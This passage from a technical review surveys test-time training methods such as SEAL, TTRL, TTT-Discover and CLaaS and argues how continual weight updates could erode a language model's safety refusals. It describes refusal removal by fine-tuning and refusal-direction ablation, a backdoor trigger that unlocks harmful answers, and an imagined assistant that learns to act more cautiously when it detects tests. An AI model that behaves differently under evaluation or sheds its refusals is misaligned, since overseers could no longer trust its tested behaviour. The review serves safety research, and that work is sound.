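Other methods give the model less control. ThetaEvolve updates a model by reinforcement learning while the model searches for solutions to a problem, but it uses a fixed update rule chosen by people. Cheong and colleagues describe ThetaEvolve as complementary to their work. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, the model also trains on its own written reasoning about a single problem.

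The revised SEAL paper, which Zweiger and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, includes tests with models of different sizes. Pari told VentureBeat that larger models write more useful self-edits. He also said the team had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains or model architectures.

### Traits the reward doesn't test

Most methods so far train on data from outside the model, or on versions of it made with fixed transformations that people designed. In SEAL, the model writes much of the text that will change its weights, and the reward depends only on how that text affects performance on the target task. This is why the made-up line about the lighthouse keeper survives, and a side effect on the model's behaviour could survive for the same reason.

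No experiment in either paper includes a harmful request. Zweiger and colleagues' SQuAD results come from a base model, which had no safety training to lose. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had both been trained further after learning to predict text, but neither group checked whether the effects of that training on behaviour survived. The experiments did measure damage to knowledge. Successive edits weakened the model's memory of earlier passages, and badly chosen settings or instructions left it worse at answering questions than before.

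The risk to safety dispositions is an inference from how the reward works. Suppose that two self-edits both raise accuracy to 60%, but one also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Both count as successes under the binary reward because both improve the score, so the outer loop does not favor the harmless one. The reward offers some protection against severe damage, because a model that can no longer write coherent sentences will also fail the questions, but none against a narrow change that leaves question-answering intact.

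The loop would not necessarily weaken refusals. Training on a few sentences about a lighthouse may barely affect them, and selection won't favour side effects that are unrelated to the score. The danger would be greater if weaker refusals raised the score. A question-answering test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a self-edit that made the model less likely to refuse could score slightly higher. This effect is probably negligible on SQuAD, because models rarely refuse its questions. It could be larger for passages about toxic chemicals or computer security, where a cautious model might refuse to answer even harmless questions.

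A model with firm safety training may leave dangerous details out of its self-edits, or add warnings that reinforce its existing behaviour. But ReST-EM changes the same weights that produce this caution. If one round makes the model write less carefully, its next self-edits will be less careful too, and the change could compound. The shrinking rewrites are a measured example of a writing habit changing from round to round, although that habit was length, which is unrelated to safety.

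Zweiger and colleagues mention that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits for a student. The student's updates would then not directly change the model that writes the edits, though the teacher would still be trained with the same kind of reward. They also suggest that a model could write its own test questions, so that SEAL could learn from texts that have none. The model would then control both the training data and the test, and the test would not measure any trait that its questions left out.

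A developer could add harmful requests to τ and withhold the reward when compliance rises. VentureBeat reports that, in principle, a suitable reward could teach a SEAL model to avoid training on harmful or malicious inputs, but it describes no experiment testing this. However, with 100 test requests and a harmful-compliance rate of 5%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the test could not detect an edit that raised the rate by 0.1 percentage points. If an operator kept 50 such edits because each passed the test, and their effects added up, the rate would double to 10%.

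## Reinforcement and self-supervised learning on a stream of incoming tasks

SEAL needs test questions with known answers to learn which self-edits help. Tasks that arrive during use rarely come with answers, so a model that learns from them needs another signal. It can use agreement among its own outputs, or the outcome of its work, such as whether a program passes its tests. Some methods that learn this way also keep their weight updates from one task to the next.

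### TTRL: rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) replaces the missing answer with a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have a model answer each question many times and treat the most common answer, y, as correct. An attempt that gives the answer ŷᵢ then earns the reward

R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

and the update moves the weights θ towards a higher expected reward:

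θ ← θ + η ∇E[R]

The main experiments use the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, which makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. For each question, the model produces 64 answers for the vote and trains on 32 of them.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers divide 36 exactly. The correct answer is 9, but a model that lists the divisors in pairs may count 6 × 6 twice and answer 10. Ten sampled answers might look like this:

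| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 9 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The update makes the double-counting mistake more likely and penalizes the correct answer as much as the two stray ones. If each update multiplies the odds of answering 10 by 1.5, the probability of that answer rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77% over three updates. The probability of answering 9, the correct answer, falls from 30% to 24%, 18% and 14%, and is about 1% after ten updates. A vote over a frozen model's answers would also pick 10, but the model would still answer correctly in three attempts out of ten.

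*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer receives the reward and its share of the vote grows each round. The proposed fix is to verify answers with a tool, which can shift the consensus away from the wrong answer.

More sampling helps with only some of these errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong from cases where a less likely answer happens to win the vote in a small sample. If the model answered 9 half of the time and 10 in 30% of attempts, 10 would get more votes than 9 in about 18% of samples of ten, but in only about 3% of samples of 64. If 10 were instead the model's most likely answer, a larger sample would make the wrong result more certain.

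The vote also discards its margin, since the winning answer gets a reward of 1 whether it wins narrowly or by a lot. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for this, and adds that the correct answer is not always the most frequent, especially on complex problems. The same mechanism affects behaviour as well as arithmetic. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found that TTRL amplifies refusal or compliance, whichever already dominates on the prompts it trains on.

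TTRL nevertheless raised scores substantially on most of the tests that Zuo and colleagues tried. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
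| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The model practises on the same questions it is later scored on, up to 80 times each for AIME 2024. It never receives the answers, but the results are still for a fixed set of questions rather than for questions arriving one at a time. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on any one of the benchmarks also improved its scores on the others, which is some evidence that the skill carries over.

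The gains depend heavily on the model, averaging 24 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral-Nemo found the right answer too rarely on AIME 2024 for a majority vote to select it, and its score fell from 0.8% to zero.

More surprisingly, the trained models beat the original model's majority vote, which supplied the first rewards. This is possible because the vote is recomputed from new answers as the model improves. Training on questions where the vote is right can teach the model a method that corrects the vote on other questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on AMC problems, the accuracy of single answers and of the vote rose together.

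### Lowering the perplexity of the questions

A cheaper approach is to train on the questions without answering them. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model to a new subject by training a LoRA adapter to lower the perplexity of incoming prompts. For a prompt x, original weights Θ and an adapter ΔΘ, the method solves

minimise P(x; Θ + ΔΘ) over ΔΘ

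where P is the perplexity. What a user cares about is the perplexity of the correct answer given the prompt, but the model has no answer to train on. The paper's justification is that the same parameters influence both quantities, and that the two moved in the same direction in its experiments.

This is dynamic evaluation with a different goal, since predicting the questions better is useful here only if it improves the answers. The method depends on the gradients of the two losses being correlated, the condition Sun and colleagues identified for their rotation task. That seems likely when the questions contain unfamiliar terms, since learning how veterinarians write about a disease could help the model write a reply. It seems less likely for multiplication, where learning to predict the wording of "What is 17 times 24?" does little to help the model find 408.

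The results from Saka and SEAL also suggest that training on users' prompts would bring only modest gains, since next-token training taught few usable facts even from books and encyclopedia passages. The loss is computed the same way for true and false statements. If many users ask why a certain vitamin cures influenza, lowering the perplexity of their prompts raises the probability the model assigns to text containing that false premise.

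### Training on one hard problem

When software can measure the quality of a solution, that measurement can serve as the reward in place of a vote or a perplexity score. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use such measurements to train a model on a single unsolved problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, aims to find one solution better than any already known. For a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the reward is the inverse of its running time. For some mathematical problems, the reward is the inverse of an upper bound that the solution establishes.

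Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is a poor fit for this aim. If the best known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 might be a breakthrough, yet its reward would be only slightly higher. A model could raise its average by producing safe, fairly fast kernels and never try anything riskier. TTT-Discover therefore maximises a different quantity over the attempts that begin from the same starting point:

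J(θ) = log E[exp(βR)]

β controls how strongly the update favors the attempts with the highest rewards. An attempt with reward R receives the weight exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)], and the update depends on how far this weight is above or below its average of 1.

| Reward | Ordinary update: reward minus average | TTT-Discover with β = 3: weight minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.17 | −0.99 |
| 2.5 | +0.33 | −0.45 |
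| 3 | +0.83 | +1.45 |

The new rule discourages the second-best attempt, which the ordinary rule encourages. A large β makes early training unstable, and a small one gives too weak a signal once improvements become rare, so the software adjusts β for each starting point. Another term penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The method also keeps earlier solutions and starts new attempts from them. It favours starting points whose best descendant scored highly, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. AlphaEvolve, an earlier Google system, also reuses past attempts, but it puts them in the prompt and leaves the model's weights frozen.

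Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Training on one problem took 50 steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts, and cost about $500 on Tinker, a commercial training service from Thinking Machines.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
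| GPU kernel on an A100 (lower is better) | 4,531 μs | none given | 2,198 μs |
| GPU kernel on an H100 (lower is better) | 1,371 μs | none given | 1,161 μs |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none given | 0.71 |

These improvements vary widely in size. The A100 kernel runs in less than half the time of the best human entry, while the contest score exceeds the human record by about 0.01%. The bound for the Erdős problem improved by only 0.000048, though that is 16 times the previous AI system's gain over the human result. Experts or contest organisers reviewed the solutions.

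To test the updates fairly, the team also gave the frozen model 25,600 independent attempts. On the kernel problem, the trained model's attempts improved steadily and eventually beat the human record, and its final reward distribution was better than the frozen model's. TTT-Discover also outperformed ThetaEvolve when both used the same model and amount of computation. A comparison with OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, is less reliable because OpenEvolve's long prompts filled the context window and cut off many of its answers.

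The search produces a program or a mathematical object that people can check without the model, so an operator can delete the adapter afterward without losing anything needed. This is harder when the model is learning to do better on the next task, because the adapter holds what it has learned.

### CLaaS: an adapter that persists across tasks

*CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), proposes a system that keeps training an agent while people use it. An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, often with tools. The system runs behind an ordinary chat interface. One processor answers requests and stores each conversation with a reward from an automatic checker. A second processor trains a LoRA adapter on a sample of the stored conversations and loads the new version into the running model.

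An agent usually gets only one attempt at a real task, since it can't unsend an email to try a different wording. GRPO needs to compare several attempts at the same task, so CLaaS uses algorithms that can learn from one. It gets more from each conversation by keeping it in the store, called a replay buffer, and reusing it in later updates. With one of these algorithms, REINFORCE++, keeping conversations available for longer improved performance up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50, when many of the stored conversations came from earlier versions of the model.

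The experiment used Qwen3-8B and 100 scenarios. In each, the model had to follow several complex rules in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) while another model, the attacker, played a user trying to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the model improved. It reduced the original model's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

| Method | Success on scenarios not yet reached | Loss on earlier scenarios | Final success |
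|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | not given | not given | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

SDPO, or self-distillation, performed best. It gives a copy of the model extra information, such as feedback on a failed attempt, and trains the original, which is not given that information, to match the copy's next-token probabilities. Saka's procedure for writing rules into the weights was similar.

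The result shows that updates during use can make a model better at following its operator's rules. But the reward measured that same behaviour, and the test didn't cover any other. Fallah and colleagues describe the system as a prototype, tested on one small model and one kind of task.

### A direct comparison of context and weights

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, got a different result. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, 21 file-management tasks in simulated apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory and 44 faulty database queries. Tasks within an environment share details that an agent can learn, such as how the code or database is organised.

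The agent is scored on its first 16 attempts at each new task. It learns from these attempts only afterwards, so the score depends on what it learned from earlier tasks. It then makes more attempts at the same task, which provide experience but don't count toward the score. The researchers repeated this with five task orders per environment.

They compared a frozen baseline with 14 mechanisms: four ways of managing context, two kinds of weight update, and the eight combinations. The context methods replay earlier attempts in full, including the feedback, up to a limit of about 76,000 tokens. The method that performs best on average keeps one successful attempt per task and stops adding attempts when it reaches the limit. The weight updates use GRPO or SDPO to train an adapter that persists across tasks.

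| Mechanism | Python bugs | File tasks | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO alone | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO alone | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best context method | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Same context with SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
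| Same context with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone added 20.6 points to the baseline, and GRPO added another 2.2. The 2.2-point gain is uncertain because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points and accuracy on the file tasks fell. GRPO helped most with the weakest context method, which keeps the best attempt from each round even if it failed. That method scored 43.5% alone and 49.8% with GRPO, and it improved in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. Keeping only successful attempts, with no training, raised its score almost as much, to 49.4%. With the other three context methods, GRPO added 1.1 to 2.4 points.

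With old attempts in context, the agent spent less time looking up things it had already seen, but records of its actions show that it also skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running one first. Adding GRPO brought many of these checks back while keeping the saving on lookups. In one file task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt with context alone, it requested $31.25 from each roommate and finished. In an attempt with GRPO as well, it calculated $29.75, read the payment requests back and then finished. This fits the idea that rewards correct bad habits that the old attempts encourage, but Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't test whether the extra checks caused the higher scores.

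The adapter also preserves some of the agent's learning when an operator clears the context. The researchers retested agents trained with both methods on tasks the agents had already encountered. On the Python bugs, one such agent solved 43.8% with both its adapter and its stored attempts, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the stored attempts alone. The agent may have memorised these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Either way, deleting the conversation history does not fully reset the agent.

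### Why weight updates win in some studies

The results most likely disagree because the agents had to learn different things. In the Apple comparison, an old attempt often contains information that the next task needs, such as a function's name or a thermometer's location, and the agent can copy it from its context. In the *CLaaS* experiment, the rules and attacks varied, so a transcript of one conversation gave little direct help with the next. The model needed a general habit of following its instructions under pressure. Saka's results also fit this distinction.

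The training procedures differed too, which may help explain why SDPO ranked first in one study and last in the other. In the Apple comparison, SDPO took three gradient steps per task and GRPO took eight. CLaaS could reuse a conversation in up to 50 SDPO updates. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest another possibility, that SDPO's better-informed copy takes shortcuts and passes them on. GRPO also learned from groups of 16 attempts at the same task, an advantage many deployed agents would lack. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation remains an inference from two quite different experiments.

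Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B as the tasks or the facts behind them changed. When training moved from tool use to finance and then biology, GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

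SDFT did badly when facts changed. In a test that gave the models monthly revisions of Wikipedia, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from zero to one. GRPO learned some of the new facts with less damage, but it did poorly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward is mostly noise and can reinforce the wrong answer. In-Place TTT, which resets after every input, stayed close to its starting score throughout.

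Keeping the weights frozen doesn't prevent forgetting either. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of tasks that required asking the user for missing details, then a series in which nothing was missing and asking was a mistake. Rewriting the prompt with GEPA raised the score on the first kind of task by 15.5 points, but rewriting it again for the second kind erased 13 of those points.

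### What is in use in late 2026

Indirect evidence suggests that major providers still keep a model's weights fixed during ordinary use. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wrote in October 2026 that retraining a language model after every session is prohibitively expensive. They studied agents that change their prompts, notes and code while the weights stay frozen. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, from November, also describes fixing the parameters before deployment as the usual practice.

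Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, report the same from the perspective of businesses that use agents. They say deployed models rarely, if ever, receive new weights, and attribute this to the cost of training systems, the risk of forgetting and the need for a new safety evaluation after every update. Their employer sells an external memory for agents, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise these obstacles, but the obstacles are real.

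Their experiment also shows why a company might skip weight updates. They stored written lessons from simulated bank customer-service tasks and let a frozen model search them. The model's success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it was given the correct actions after a failure. The agent saw each task four times, so part of this gain comes from remembering the solution to the same task.

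All of this describes general practice rather than how any particular provider says it runs its own models, so one company or product could be an exception. The distinction between a new version and a persistent update also depends on timing. If a company trained on the morning's tasks and released the result that afternoon, it could call the model a new version, but users would have much the same experience as with a persistent update.

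A company with a few hundred dollars and an automatic checker can already run an agent whose adapter changes between one customer's task and the next, without waiting for the large providers to offer this. The weights of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b are public, Fallah and colleagues ran their whole system on two H100 processors, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues paid for training by the job.

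## What it would take to overwrite a safety disposition

An agent that keeps updating its adapter might one day fulfil a harmful request that it used to refuse. This could happen in four ways, and the remedy depends on which one it was:

- An update can erase the disposition by changing the weights behind the refusals until no trace of it remains.
- An added component, such as an adapter or a memory module, can override the disposition while the original weights survive.
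- Text in the context window can shift the model's behaviour without changing any parameter.
- Training can strengthen a tendency the model already had, such as complying with certain kinds of harmful request.

Overriding is the easiest to test for. The operator deletes the adapter or resets the memory, then resends the same requests. If the model goes back to refusing them, the original weights still held the disposition.

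To check whether context affects compliance, the operator gives the same text to a frozen copy of the model. If the frozen copy complies just as often, the weight updates aren't the cause. Context alone can have a large effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), the base model Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

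Erasure is harder to establish, because a model can behave as if it never had safety training and still keep traces of it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base models to give safe answers, then fine-tuned them on unsafe ones until their safety scores returned to near the starting level. When they trained the models on safe answers again, those with more safety training in the first round relearned faster, so the unsafe training had suppressed part of the disposition without removing it. This suggests testing for erasure by comparing how fast the changed model relearns to refuse with how fast a similar model learns it for the first time. If the speeds are equal, little of the disposition was left.

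Huang and colleagues found the same effect in the other direction. Models that had learned to misbehave and then received corrective training became misaligned again after a few training steps on bad data. Restoring an earlier copy of a damaged model is therefore a better remedy than retraining it. Their experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning of models with up to about eight billion parameters.

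To test for strengthening, the operator can sort requests by how often the original model refused them. If training raises the refusal rate on requests the model often refused and lowers it on those it rarely refused, it has amplified existing tendencies, as Khattar and colleagues found with TTRL. Strengthening and overriding can occur together, since an adapter can amplify a tendency. Deleting the adapter would then undo the change.

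The argument that test-time training endangers safety dispositions has five premises: the dispositions depend on particular weights or activations, updates during use change or bypass these, the loss used for the updates doesn't protect the dispositions, the change lasts long enough to matter, and nobody retests the changed model.

### Safety dispositions depend on particular weights or activations

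The first evidence came from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models and sent them 330 requests from 11 prohibited categories. They measured the harmful-compliance rate, which is the share of answers that GPT-4 rated 5 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Training on ten examples that had no harmful content but taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" raised the rate by up to 87.3 percentage points.

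More surprisingly, harmless data also weakened refusals. The table shows the rate of compliance with harmful requests before and after one training pass through each of two collections of everyday instructions with answers, Alpaca and Dolly.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
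| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues suggested why so little training is enough. They found that a chat model differs from its base version mainly in the first few tokens of its answers to harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of these answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

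Safety training that mostly affects the first few words of a response is called shallow safety alignment. Training examples rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so the model gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. Fine-tuning can undo the safety training by changing the probabilities of a few opening words. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

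Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the disposition in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector r called the refusal direction. Adding r to the activations made models refuse even to list the health benefits of yoga. To remove it, they changed each activation vector x to

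x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀ x

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This made 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, comply with many requests they had refused. Applying the same subtraction to every weight matrix that writes to these activations, W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W, has exactly the same effect. A component that changes activations in the right way could therefore disable refusals while all the original weights stay intact.

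The system prompt still affects how often the model complies with harmful requests after such an edit. The edited Llama-2 7B fulfilled 79.9% of HarmBench requests with no system prompt, but 22.6% with its default one. The edited Llama-2 70B fulfilled 62.9% without a system prompt and 4.4% with the default.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and other components of refusal remained after the researchers removed one. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated the model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

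Researchers have also qualified the claim that safety training is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that opens the assistant's turn and inserted it partway through harmful answers. The activations at this marker distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the answer had gone, so the model's recognition of harm is not confined to the opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training did, including deep into the answer. Shallow safety therefore seems to result from common training methods, which developers could change. These findings weaken the claim without refuting it, and they suggest that an update may have to disturb several mechanisms to remove all refusals.

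### Updates change or bypass them

A simple estimate shows when a gradient step weakens refusal. As *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) sets out, a small weight change alters an output's log-probability by approximately the inner product of that change and the log-probability's gradient. A gradient step changes the weights by −η∇ℓ, so

Δ log p(refusal) ≈ −η ∇log p(refusal) · ∇ℓ

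To compute the inner product, we multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add the results. For example, a model might have two weights, a refusal gradient of (0.3, 0.1), a refusal probability of 98% and a step size of 0.1.

| Gradient of the loss on the new text | Inner product | Refusal after the step |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.05 | 97.5% |
| (0.1, −0.3) | 0 | 98.0% |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.05 | 98.5% |

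Training on these texts can make refusal less likely even if none of them mentions a harmful request, because the weight changes that lower the loss on them may also lower the probability of refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses a related estimate to score how much individual training examples degrade safety. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's version of the estimate to the opposite problem, in which models refuse harmless requests.

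*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formalises, then argues against, the optimistic view that unrelated gradients should have an inner product close to zero in a model with billions of weights. On that view, if safety depends on 100 directions in a space of eight billion dimensions, a random update has only about one part in 80 million of its squared length in those directions.

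Springer and colleagues reply that real updates aren't random and that training follows a curved path. Each step changes the gradient slightly, so a path that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can bend towards them. Under their conditions, movement in those directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16 in the early stages.

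The paper calls this degradation inevitable, but that holds only if the path bends toward the sensitive directions. Its theorem assumes this bend, which couldn't be measured directly because the calculation takes too much computing power for large models. The paper does report tests of a simpler score for how much an update overlaps with those directions. In fully fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, the score mostly separated datasets that weakened safety from those that did little harm. The relationship was unclear for LoRA adapters, which many test-time methods use. The path also has no chance to bend if a method takes one step and then resets.

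The training method also affects how much a model's behaviour shifts. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four chat models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 traits, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and about as many scores improved as got worse. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers shifted them by 1.53 points. This is a good reason to worry less about an agent that learns from reliable tests with GRPO, but it is less reassuring about TTRL, where the reward comes from the model's own majority answer.

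### The loss does not protect them

Neither the next-token loss on a novel nor a reward for correct answers includes a term for refusing harmful requests, but a developer can add one, usually a KL penalty. This penalty grows as the updated model's next-token probabilities move away from a reference model's. When Elcock and colleagues added a strong KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, the average shift across two models fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty also removed some improvements, because it discourages every departure from the reference model.

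In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) strengthened the penalty only when a classifier flagged the training data as risky. They fine-tuned five models of three to eight billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Harmful compliance rose to about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed between 1.7% and 9.1% with their penalty. The premise therefore holds for the losses most test-time methods use, but not for weight updates in general. TTT-Discover already penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, and the rewards in CLaaS directly encourage the model to follow its operator's rules.

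A penalty on changes in a model's predictions directly constrains the model only on the text used to compute it. If a model trains on a novel and the penalty compares old and new predictions only on that novel, its answers to harmful requests could change even while its predictions on the novel stay close to the reference. Adding examples of refusals to the training data addresses this more directly, but it doesn't always work completely. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, mixing in 1,000 safety examples reduced its harmful-compliance rate after training from 31.8% to 22.1%, which was still four times its original rate.

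### The change lasts long enough to matter

Suppose that a model refuses a certain harmful request 98% of the time. Its odds of refusing are 49 to 1, and its log-odds, the natural logarithm of 49, are about 3.89. The gradient estimate applies to log-odds as well, after dividing by the probability of not refusing. Suppose also that every update lowers the log-odds by 0.5. These are invented numbers, and they give the following probabilities:

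| Updates kept | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 94.7% |
| 4 | 86.9% |
| 6 | 70.9% |
| 8 | 47.3% |

Refusal falls to about 47% if the operator keeps all eight updates, but never below about 97% if the operator resets the model after each one. The first update lowers refusal by 1.3 percentage points and the eighth by 12.4, although both change the log-odds by the same amount. Huang and colleagues derive the same effect for alignment in general, with the influence of a small push proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an aligned answer. This factor is about 13 times larger at 50% than at 98%, so an operator who tests after one or two updates may see almost nothing wrong.

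A fall of 0.5 per update is large for ordinary text. In the six-step attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the log-odds of harmful compliance rose by about 6.2, or roughly one per step. One pass through Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples raised the same model's log-odds by about 4.2, but this took roughly 400 steps, so the average rise was only about 0.01 per step. These figures come from rates across many requests, so they are only a rough guide to any one request. The damage may also come early, since Springer and colleagues cite experiments with harmless data in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps.

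The example also assumes that every update lowers the log-odds of refusal. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower them by 0.5, the typical change after eight updates would be about 1.4 instead of 4, and a fall of 1.4 would leave refusal at about 92%. Updates are more likely to move in the same direction when the data or reward consistently favours compliance, for example because users approve of helpful answers and complain about refusals.

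A reset stops the changes from adding up, but it can't undo an answer the model has already given. In the example, 1,000 sessions that each include one update before a single harmful request would produce 33 harmful answers, compared with 20 from a frozen model. A reset also does little for a long session if eight updates happen before the harmful request.

### Nobody tests the changed model again

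The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations of a continually learning model go out of date. An institute that tests whether a model gives meaningful help with biological weapons assumes that the public will use the same model it tested. If the model keeps learning after release, it gradually becomes a different system from the one the institute's report describes.

The essay suggests how this might happen to CodeBot, an imagined coding assistant. CodeBot gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities by discussing them with security researchers. Some users object to refusals because they are professionals testing their own systems, and CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people. It might also learn to recognise formal test questions and answer them more cautiously than everyday requests.

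An operator could retest the model after each update. That seems practical for one adapter that changes once a day, since software can send a few hundred requests and grade the answers. It would be much harder for a model that updates separately for every user after every 1,000 tokens. According to the Oxford essay, a model that learns from its interactions may also learn from the tests, unless the operator runs them on a frozen copy.

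Repeated tests can also miss a change. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary refusals and on harmful answers to requests that ended in three made-up words. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in the normal test, but to 63.3% when the same requests ended in those words.

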